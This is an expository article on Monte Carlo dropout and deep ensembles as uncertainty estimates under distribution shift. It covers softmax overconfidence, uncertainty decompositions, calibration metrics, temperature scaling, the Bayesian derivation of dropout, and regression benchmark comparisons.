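# Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as measures of uncertainty under distribution shift

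## Distribution shift and how uncertainty estimates are judged

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are two methods of estimating how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. Both average several predictions and use the spread among them as a sign that the input may lie outside what the network learned. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) as a measure of uncertainty. The method runs one trained network many times with random units switched off. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same design that start from different random weights and train separately. An ensemble of five therefore needs about five training runs, while MC dropout needs one. How far an engineer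 can rely on MC dropout to flag inputs outside a network's competence depends on the kind of unfamiliar input and on what counts as a good estimate.

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each step. This keeps the network from depending on any one unit and reduces overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance patterns in its training data. MC dropout also zeroes units at random during prediction, when dropout is normally turned off.

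Averaging the predictions of several models is a separate, long-established idea. Averaging partly cancels mistakes that differ between models, and it gives a less confident prediction than the individual models do when their predictions conflict.

### Why a confident output is not enough

Suppose that a network trained on handwritten digits receives a photograph of a shirt and outputs the digit 8 with probability 0.99. A classifier of this sort computes one raw score, a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

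$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities must add up to one across the ten digits, so the network cannot answer that the picture is not a digit. The 0.99 reflects only how far one logit exceeds the rest. With two classes, a margin of 4.6 yields 0.99 and a margin of 9.2 yields 0.9999, wherever the input came from. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that people often mistake this output for the model's confidence. A network fitted to data in one region extends its curve beyond that region, and the softmax converts the extension into near-certainty.

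Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the architecture of a very common family of networks causes this overconfidence. A ReLU network, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, on each. If an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays in one region. The logits then change linearly with α, the margin between the largest and the others grows without limit, and the probability of one class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, their networks reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for CIFAR-10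 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They acknowledge that the theorem has limited application to images, since pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled indefinitely. But even after they forced the scaled noise back into that range, at least 98.7% of it still received more than 95% confidence.

Real images from the wrong source cause a milder form of the same problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave an MNIST classifier pictures of typeface characters and found an average confidence of 92%. The average on digits it misclassified was 86%. Both figures are too high to take at face value, but confidence was still useful for telling digits from typeface characters, because a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen typeface character 85% of the time.

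That result is typical. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that plain softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% on this kind of pairwise test, where chance is 50%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this to the late layers of a network responding to the features that distinguish the training classes. An image without those features tends to produce weak activations there, which shrinks the logits and lowers the confidence. They attribute softmax confidence's failures on image benchmarks mostly to unfamiliar images whose final-layer activations overlap with those of training images, and less to overconfident extrapolation. Since a single network's confidence is already informative, the case for MC dropout or an ensemble has to be that several predictions add enough to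 justify the extra computation.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term covers situations that call for quite different behaviour from the model. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019), a large comparison of methods, separated inputs that still belong to one of the known classes from inputs that belong to none.

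In the most controlled experiments, researchers keep the classes the same and degrade the test photographs in graded steps by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise. The original labels still apply, so researchers can measure accuracy at every step. As accuracy falls, Ovadia and colleagues want uncertainty to rise enough that average confidence still matches accuracy. If a network is right on 95% of clean images and 60% of badly blurred ones, its average confidence should drop from about 0.95 to about 0.60.

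Data can also shift when a model is used at a new site or a later date. The task stays the same, but a new hospital has a different scanner and different patients, or, in an example from Ovadia and colleagues, an online service's data change with the time of day, the season and popular trends. The ideal is the same as for corrupted inputs, but nobody controls the severity of the shift, and labels may arrive late or never. Uncertainty estimates made one input at a time cannot reveal every shift of this kind. If a disease is three times as common at the new hospital but each scan looks like scans from the old one, the model's probabilities will be wrong even though no individual scan is unfamiliar.

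An input may also come from a class on which the network never trained, such as a shirt shown to a digit classifier. The term out-of-distribution (OOD) is clearer when kept for such inputs, although some authors use it for all shifted data. Every prediction on them is an error, because none of the available classes is right. Perfect calibration would therefore require a confidence of zero, but the largest softmax probability over $K$ classes cannot be below $1/K$. At best, the network can give a nearly flat distribution. Failing that, its uncertainty should be reliably higher than on familiar inputs, so that a threshold can separate the two. That threshold should not flag a lightly blurred image of a cat if the network can still classify it.

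### Noise, ignorance and disagreement

A network can also be uncertain about a familiar input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could in principle reduce it. In the examples of Pearce and colleagues, a digit classifier has aleatoric uncertainty about a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a picture of clothing. The distinction matters in practice because high epistemic uncertainty is expected when a model is outside its competence, whereas high aleatoric uncertainty can occur well within it.

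With several predictions for the same input, one can try to put numbers on the two. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the distributions that come from $N$ dropout passes or ensemble members, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The entropy of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when $K$ classes share it equally; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Three quantities follow:

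- Predictive entropy, the total uncertainty: $H(\bar p)$
- Expected entropy, the estimate of the aleatoric part: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$
- Mutual information, the estimate of the epistemic part: $I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$

Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Mutual information, the usual measure of disagreement, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus expected entropy. It measures how much the predicted class depends on which of the $N$ predictions is used. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that it is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. It is zero exactly when all the predictions are the same.

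Four predictions on a problem with two classes, A and B, show the difference:

| Probability of class A in the four predictions | Average | Total (nats) | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

An average probability of 0.5 could mean either that all four predictions are 0.5, as for a coin toss, or that confident predictions contradict each other. If the input is a shirt and all four predictions give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, every measure of uncertainty is low. Disagreement is therefore not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input, because no formula guarantees that dropout passes or ensemble members will differ on it.

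Variance can be decomposed in the same way. For a single class, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ equals the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ plus the variance of the $p_i$, which measures disagreement. For the contradictory predictions in the table, this gives 0.25 = 0.0099 + 0.2401, so nearly all of the total variance comes from disagreement.

It is less clear that the names of the two parts are accurate. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either part depending on the class of model and the features it uses. If two patients have identical X-rays but different diagnoses, the difference is noise for a model that uses only X-rays, but missing knowledge for a doctor who could order a blood test. The literature also contains many competing definitions (*Subjective Risk Decomposition*,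 2026).

Others object to the formulas. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the mathematics but denies that the resulting quantities are suitable measures of uncertainty. Mutual information has the known fault that it is not highest under complete ignorance, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among its reasons for preferring variance. For example, if complete ignorance between two classes is represented by predictions spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, total entropy is 0.693 and expected entropy is exactly 0.5. Mutual information is the difference, 0.193, far less than the 0.637 for the four contradictory predictions. That looks wrong for a measure of ignorance, though it is arguably what one wants for detecting conflict between predictions.

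Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that having few predictions also restricts which combinations of disagreement and expected entropy are possible near certainty. Four completely certain binary predictions, for example, can split only 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so their disagreement can only be 0, 0.562 or 0.693 nats. The impossible combinations extend up to an expected entropy of $\ln 2 / N$ for $N$ predictions, about 0.17 nats for four and 0.14 for five (proved for two classes and conjectured for more). When all the predictions are confident enough of the same class that total uncertainty is close to zero, expected entropy must exceed disagreement. The paper's experiments with image classifiers support this. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, disagreement fell to about 20% of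 total uncertainty, and the supposedly aleatoric part was often better at detecting classes withheld from training. Low disagreement among a few large, confident networks is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar.

### Scores for predicted probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. An accurate network may be badly calibrated, and one that is often wrong may still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

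Two common scores measure the quality of the whole predicted distribution, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class, usually averaged over the test cases. A probability of 0.99 on the true class gives an NLL of 0.01, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The Brier score takes the squared difference between each predicted probability and the ideal value (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) and, in the version that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use, averages over the classes. With two classes, a mistake made at 0.99 confidence scores 0.98 and an even split scores 0.25. Because NLL, unlike the Brier score, has no upper limit, Ovadia and colleagues warn that it can over-emphasise very small probabilities. Both are proper scoring rules, and only the true distribution achieves the best expected score.

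Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting the $n$ predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $b$ weighted by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

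If a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and 60 are right, they fall into one bin with a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3. Adding 100 predictions with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right, lowers the ECE to 0.15, because the new bin has no gap and carries half the weight. The first 100 predictions are still as overconfident as before.

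A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are useless for finding errors. A classifier that is right on 80 of 100 inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every one has an ECE of zero, but its 20 errors have the same confidence as its 80 correct predictions. A similar case shows why ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of all inputs belong to class A and half to class B, with no ambiguity about any input. A model that outputs 0.5 for everything has an ECE of zero, and so does a model that identifies every input with certainty. NLL distinguishes the two, at 0.693 for the first and 0 for the second. Ovadia and colleagues make the general point that a model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it always returns the overall class frequencies.

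### Scores for detection and for intervals

A classifier can also be poorly calibrated and still separate its errors from its right answers. If every right answer has confidence 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, a classifier with 80% accuracy has an ECE of about 0.19, but a threshold between the two values separates all the errors from the right answers. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified or OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correctly classified or familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 85% for digits against typeface characters was an AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as distinct tasks, and a method may be better at one than the other.

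AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it can make a method look more useful than it is. Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers, yet a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

In selective prediction, a system answers when its uncertainty is below a chosen threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person or another system. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the uncertain ones to a human. The natural way to evaluate such a system is to measure its accuracy on the cases it answers, along with how many it answers. Under distribution shift, wrong answers may no longer have higher uncertainty than correct ones. Even if they do, the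 uncertainty estimates may all rise or fall, so that a threshold set on familiar data rejects almost everything or almost nothing.

When the output is a number, such as a temperature or a dose, the model predicts an interval instead of class probabilities. Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals, which is compared with the intended share. If 90% intervals contain only 72 of 100 true values, they are too narrow. Like ECE, coverage can be good even when the predictions are uninformative. For example, using the 5th to 95th percentile range of past values as the interval for every input gives 90% coverage as long as the distribution doesn't shift, but provides no information about individual inputs. Interval width therefore has to be checked as well.

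### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training NLL by raising its confidence. The simplest remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which leaves the network unchanged and divides every logit by one positive number τ before the softmax. A τ above 1 flattens the distribution and a τ below 1 sharpens it. The value of τ is chosen to minimise NLL on held-out labelled data. The division does not change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same.

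Temperature scaling works well for such a small adjustment. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On the much larger ImageNet, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9%. Fitting τ takes a fraction of a second. A method that needs five training runs, or dozens of passes for each prediction, should be compared with temperature scaling as well as with the raw network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives another reason for the comparison: temperature scaling removes differences in overall confidence, which can hide other trends in calibration between models.

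The weakness of temperature scaling is that τ is fitted on held-out data, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the test data, so it corrects only the network's overconfidence on that distribution. Suppose that τ is 2. A logit margin of 4.6 then gives a confidence of 0.91 instead of 0.99, but an input with twice the margin still gets 0.99. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, such inputs always exist further from the training data, whatever fixed τ is used. In a two-class problem, τ also doesn't help to find errors, because dividing every margin by the same number leaves their order, and hence the AUROC, unchanged. With more classes the order can change somewhat. In the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling fitted on clean data lost its calibration as the shift grew, while dropout and ensembles tended to do better.

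## How Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce an uncertainty estimate

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles obtain their predictions differently but apply the same arithmetic to them. Gal and Ghahramani derived the dropout version from Bayesian statistics, and their derivation explains why training needs no changes and why their variance includes a separate noise term.

### Random masks as a distribution over weights

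Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior distribution $p(\omega)$ over all the weights, written together as $\omega$. The training inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ turn this prior into a posterior distribution $p(\omega \mid X, Y)$, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input $x^*$ is an average over all possible weights:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega$$

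Weights that fit the training data well have to give similar outputs near that data, but they may give different outputs further away, which spreads out the averaged prediction. The integral that defines this average is intractable for a neural network, so Gal and Ghahramani use variational inference. This technique replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows.

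They choose $q$ so that drawing weights from it is the same as applying dropout. For layer $i$ of the network,

$$W_i = M_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is a matrix of trainable weights. The mask $z_i$ has one random entry for each unit that feeds the layer, equal to 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the diagonal matrix sets the column of $M_i$ for each dropped unit to zero. Since $p_i$ is the probability of keeping a unit, the dropout rate is $1-p_i$.

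For example, an output might have weights 2 and 3 on two hidden units that both have the value 1. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely and give outputs of 5, 2, 3 and 0, which have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 3.25. The network produces this distribution while storing only the two weights. Many implementations also divide the surviving values by $p$, the probability of keeping a unit, which brings the mean back to 5.

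### Why ordinary dropout training fits that distribution

Variational inference measures the gap between $q$ and the posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Apart from a constant, the divergence from $q$ to the posterior equals

$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

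The integral measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the KL term penalises departures of $q$ from the prior. A few substitutions turn this expression into the quantity that dropout training already minimises.

The integral splits into one term for each of the $N$ training examples. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each term from a single random mask, and these estimates are noisy but correct on average. Dropout training does this when it draws a new mask for every example at every step.

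For regression, they assume that each observed value is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance $1/\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the precision of the observations and is unrelated to the temperature in temperature scaling. The misfit on example $n$ is then $\frac{\tau}{2}(y_n - \hat y_n)^2$ plus a constant, where $\hat y_n$ is the output under the random mask.

The prior on the weights is also Gaussian, and its width depends on a number $l$, the length-scale. A small $l$ permits large weights and rapidly varying functions, while a large $l$ favours smooth ones. The KL term then comes to roughly $\frac{p_i l^2}{2}\|M_i\|^2$ for each layer, where $\|M_i\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, plus a similar term for the biases. Dividing everything by $\tau N$ gives

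$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (y_n - \hat y_n)^2 \;+\; \sum_i \frac{p_i l^2}{2N\tau}\,\|M_i\|^2 \;+\; \text{(bias terms)}$$

A standard dropout network minimises squared error plus weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The two objectives coincide when

$$\lambda = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\tau}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

With 1,000 training examples, a keep probability of 0.9, a length-scale of 1 and a weight decay of 0.001, τ is 0.45 and the noise variance is 2.2. Reducing the weight decay to 0.0001 lowers the noise variance to 0.22, even though the data are just as noisy. The identity therefore gives a sensible variance only if someone has chosen $l$ and λ for that purpose. In their benchmark experiments, Gal and Ghahramani first searched for the τ that gave the best likelihood on held-out data, then calculated the weight decay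 from it.

The posterior in this derivation belongs to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function determines how closely the values at two inputs vary together. Gal and Ghahramani build a covariance function from the product of a hidden unit's outputs at the two inputs, averaged over random weights. Approximating this average with $K$ randomly drawn units gives a network layer with $K$ hidden units. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the next, which corresponds to stacking layers. The activation function, such as ReLU, determines the covariance function and so affects how uncertainty behaves away from the data.

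"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" claims that a dropout network is equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, but some steps in the derivation are rough. In the full derivation, each column of weights follows a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on the learned values and the other on zero. Both are so narrow that a computer rounds their width to zero, but the width can't be exactly zero because the KL term would be infinite. The formula for the weight penalty is also an approximation that needs layers with many units. Other researchers dispute the Bayesian interpretation, but rejecting it doesn't change the calculation.

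### From random passes to a mean and a variance

With the trained network in hand, the integral over weights becomes an average over $T$ random passes. For a classifier, the procedure is:

```
train one network with dropout and weight decay

for a new input x:
    for t = 1 to T:
        draw a new random mask for every dropout layer
        prob[t] = softmax(network(x, masks))
    mean_prob    = average of prob[1..T]
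    prediction   = class with the largest mean_prob
    total        = entropy(mean_prob)
    disagreement = total - average of entropy(prob[t])
```

A regression network returns one number per pass:

```
for a new input x:
    for t = 1 to T:
        draw a new random mask for every dropout layer
        y[t] = network(x, masks)
    mean     = average of y[1..T]
    variance = average of (y[t] - mean)^2  +  1/tau
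```

The classifier needs no separate noise term because its class probabilities already represent noise in the labels. Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1 for classification.

Conventional dropout makes one pass at prediction time with every unit switched on and the weights multiplied by $p$. This approximates the average prediction over dropout masks but doesn't measure the spread. MC dropout can use a network trained with conventional dropout, and its passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

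A mean and a variance don't fully describe the outputs of the passes. If half of the passes return values near 0 and the other half return values near 10, the mean is about 5, which none of them predicted. Gal and Ghahramani expect the full distribution to have many peaks and say that these two numbers give only a glimpse of it.

### The original evidence for dropout

A well-known demonstration of Monte Carlo dropout used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. The concentration rises over the years and has a regular seasonal cycle. Networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2 were trained on the earlier part of the series and then used to extrapolate it. None continued the seasonal cycle.

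At a point far beyond the training data, a five-layer ReLU network with conventional dropout predicted 0 on the normalised scale, which was clearly wrong, with no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the same network's mean was also wrong, but its passes differed more and more as the input moved away from the data. The noise term, $1/\tau$, could not have caused this widening because it is the same for every input. It was also tiny, at about 0.00001, since the precision $\tau$ was about 100,000.

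This was the original evidence that disagreement between passes grows away from the data, but the growth depended on the activation function. With tanh, whose output levels off for large inputs, in place of ReLU, the uncertainty stayed bounded, and the plot had to show eight standard deviations to make it visible. The paper attributes this to the two activation functions corresponding to different covariance functions. For the tanh network, changing the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.2 made a difference early in training but almost none by the end.

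The demonstration uses one dataset with one input variable, and readers have to judge the result by eye. It also doesn't show whether uncertainty grows because an input is far from the training data or just because the input is large. In the example with weights 2 and 3, hidden values of 10 instead of 1 would make the standard deviation ten times as large, even if the network had seen many such inputs in training. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that dropout's uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data and differ in scale between datasets, and that the model is not calibrated. They suggest ranking a new input's standard deviation against those of the training inputs. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all the others lie between 0.2 and 2, but low if they lie between 10 and 15.

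A second series, of solar irradiance, had sections missing from the middle. MC dropout filled the gaps well, but its uncertainty rose too little inside them, so the model was overconfident. A conventional Gaussian process was underconfident. Gal and Ghahramani attribute dropout's error to variational inference in general, which underestimates uncertainty unless the true posterior has the form assumed for $q$. This happens because the KL divergence penalises $q$ heavily for including weights that the posterior rules out but only lightly for omitting weights that the posterior allows.

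For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with dropout only before the final layer, at a rate of 0.5. They then ran 100 passes on each of twelve progressively rotated images of a handwritten 1. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the ranges of the logits for different digits overlapped, and the probability of the leading class could vary between passes from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The variation across passes therefore revealed uncertainty that a single softmax output could miss, though the test used only one rotated digit.

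Gal and Ghahramani also tested whether the spread was useful for making decisions. A simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. At each step it used one random dropout pass to estimate the value of its five possible actions and took the best one, so it explored more where the estimates varied more between passes. It reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. The dropout agent seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attributed this to the agent still sampling moves after the other had largely stopped exploring.

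Their only broad numerical test used ten public regression datasets, with networks of 50 or 100 hidden units. MC dropout had a better average likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten. On Boston Housing, setting the dropout rate to zero raised the negative log-likelihood from 2.46 to 2.59, so even the very low rates they used, 0.05 and 0.005, made a difference. The training and test sets were random splits of the same data, so the benchmark involved no distribution shift.

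### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative that needs little tuning. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, noted that its models and techniques were already well known. The paper contributed a specific procedure and a test of how well that procedure measures uncertainty.

The recipe begins with the training objective. Each network has to output a full probability distribution and learn by minimising a proper scoring rule. An ordinary classifier already does this, because its usual training loss is NLL. An ordinary regression network does not, because it outputs a single number and minimises squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add a second output, so that the network predicts both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input, and minimise

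$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{\bigl(y - \mu(x)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

A larger predicted variance reduces the squared-error term of the loss but increases the logarithmic term. If the mean is wrong by 2, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 16 gives 1.51, and a variance of 4 gives the lowest possible loss, 1.19. The network therefore learns to predict a larger variance for the kinds of input on which its errors tend to be large. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" uses a smooth function to keep the variance positive and adds a small minimum, such as 0.000001, for numerical stability.

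The next step is to train $M$ such networks, by default five, from different random starting weights. Each network sees the whole training set in its own random order:

```
for m = 1 to M (in parallel):
    set the weights of network m at random
    train network m on all the data, minimising NLL

for a new input x:
    classification: average the M probability distributions
    regression:     combine the M means and variances
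```

Many older ensembles used bagging, which gives each member its own training set by drawing $N$ examples with replacement from the original $N$. A given example appears at least once with probability $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, or about 63% for large $N$, so each member misses more than a third of the distinct examples. Bagging is a good way to create differences between members if their training would otherwise end at the same solution. Neural networks have many possible solutions, and "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" found that random starting weights and random data order were enough to make the members differ. Bagging made results worse in the paper's experiments, so its method leaves bagging out.

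The recipe also has an optional step, adversarial training, which aims to make predictions vary smoothly around the training examples. At each update, the computer finds the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the loss. It shifts every input value by 1% of that value's range in this direction and trains on both the original and the altered example. Adversarial training improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It did not significantly improve results on the regression benchmarks, so the main regression results come from ensembles trained without it.

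The first demonstration of deep ensembles compared four ways of drawing an uncertainty band around a curve fitted to 20 noisy points from the function $y = x^3$. Five networks trained to minimise squared error gave a poor band when it was based only on the variance of their predictions. A single network with a learned variance did better, and an ensemble of five such networks improved on it, particularly far from the data.

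### One formula for both

Let $S$ be the number of predictions, whether they come from $T$ passes or $M$ members. Each prediction is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_s$ and noise variance $\sigma_s^2$. Both methods give the $S$ Gaussians equal weight in a mixture, whose mean and variance are

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \mu_s, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \bigl(\sigma_s^2 + \mu_s^2\bigr) - \mu_*^2$$

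The variance can be rearranged as

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \sigma_s^2}_{\text{average noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (\mu_s - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Gal and Ghahramani use the same noise variance, $1/\tau$, for every dropout pass, which reduces the formula to the one in their paper. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues let each ensemble member predict its own noise variance. For a classifier, both methods average the class probabilities.

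Suppose three predictions have means of 1, 2 and 3, and each has a noise variance of 0.25. The mixture mean is 2. The average of the squared means is 14/3, or about 4.667, and subtracting the square of the mixture mean gives the variance due to disagreement among the predictions, about 0.667. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of about 0.917 and a standard deviation of about 0.957. To compute intervals, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the mixture as a single Gaussian with this mean and variance, so the 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.12 to 3.88.

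On an unfamiliar input, the three means might be −4, 2 and 8. The disagreement is then 24 and the total variance is 24.25, a clear warning. If all three means were 2, the total variance would be only 0.25, which would give no warning. The formula treats dropout passes and ensemble members identically, so any difference in how well they flag unfamiliar inputs must come from how the samples are produced. Dropout passes all use subsets of one learned set of weights, while each ensemble member learns its own set.

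Disagreement between networks alone gives poor prediction intervals because it leaves out noise in the outcome. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed this on Year Prediction MSD, a dataset of more than 500,000 songs. They trained five networks to minimise squared error, without learning a variance, and computed intervals from the networks' disagreement. Intervals that should have covered 80% of the true values covered only 20%. Ensembles that learned the variance were well calibrated on the same data.

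Dropout has the same weakness and the same fix. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared several kinds of dropout interval on spatial data. Intervals based only on the spread of the passes were too narrow to reach the intended 95% coverage. When the dropout network also learned an input-dependent noise variance, coverage was close to or slightly above 95% in nearly all settings, and the intervals were narrower than those of a Bayesian regression model. Either method can therefore use a learned variance, although only the ensemble had one in the 2017 comparison.

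### The 2017 regression comparison

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same ten regression datasets as Gal and Ghahramani. They trained five networks on each and reported NLL alongside root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical error in the predicted mean and does not depend on the predicted uncertainty. Lower values are better for both. NLL can be negative here because it uses a probability density, which can exceed 1 when the outcomes cover a narrow range.

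They copied the MC dropout figures for these datasets from the earlier paper instead of running the method again, and those figures understated how well dropout could do. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained dropout networks on nine of the ten datasets for 4,000 epochs, or complete passes through the training data, and searched for the best combination of dropout rate and τ on held-out data. The last column of the table gives the results of that search, with the sign changed to turn log-likelihood into NLL.

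| Dataset | RMSE, dropout (copied) | RMSE, ensemble | NLL, dropout (copied) | NLL, ensemble | NLL, dropout as tuned by Mukhoti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 2.93 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.20 | −1.14 |
| Naval Propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.63 | −4.45 |
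| Power Plant | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 8.85 | 8.89 | 3.59 | 3.35 | – |

Compared with the copied dropout figures, the ensemble has a lower NLL on eight of the ten datasets, although several of the gaps are too small to matter. The largest gaps are on Naval Propulsion, Energy and Yacht. The difference of 0.61 on Energy means that the ensemble gave the true values, on geometric average, about 1.8 times as much probability density as dropout did. Dropout has a lower RMSE on eight datasets, including Protein, where it scores 4.36 against the ensemble's 4.71. The ensemble therefore tended to predict outcomes less accurately but to describe their uncertainty better.

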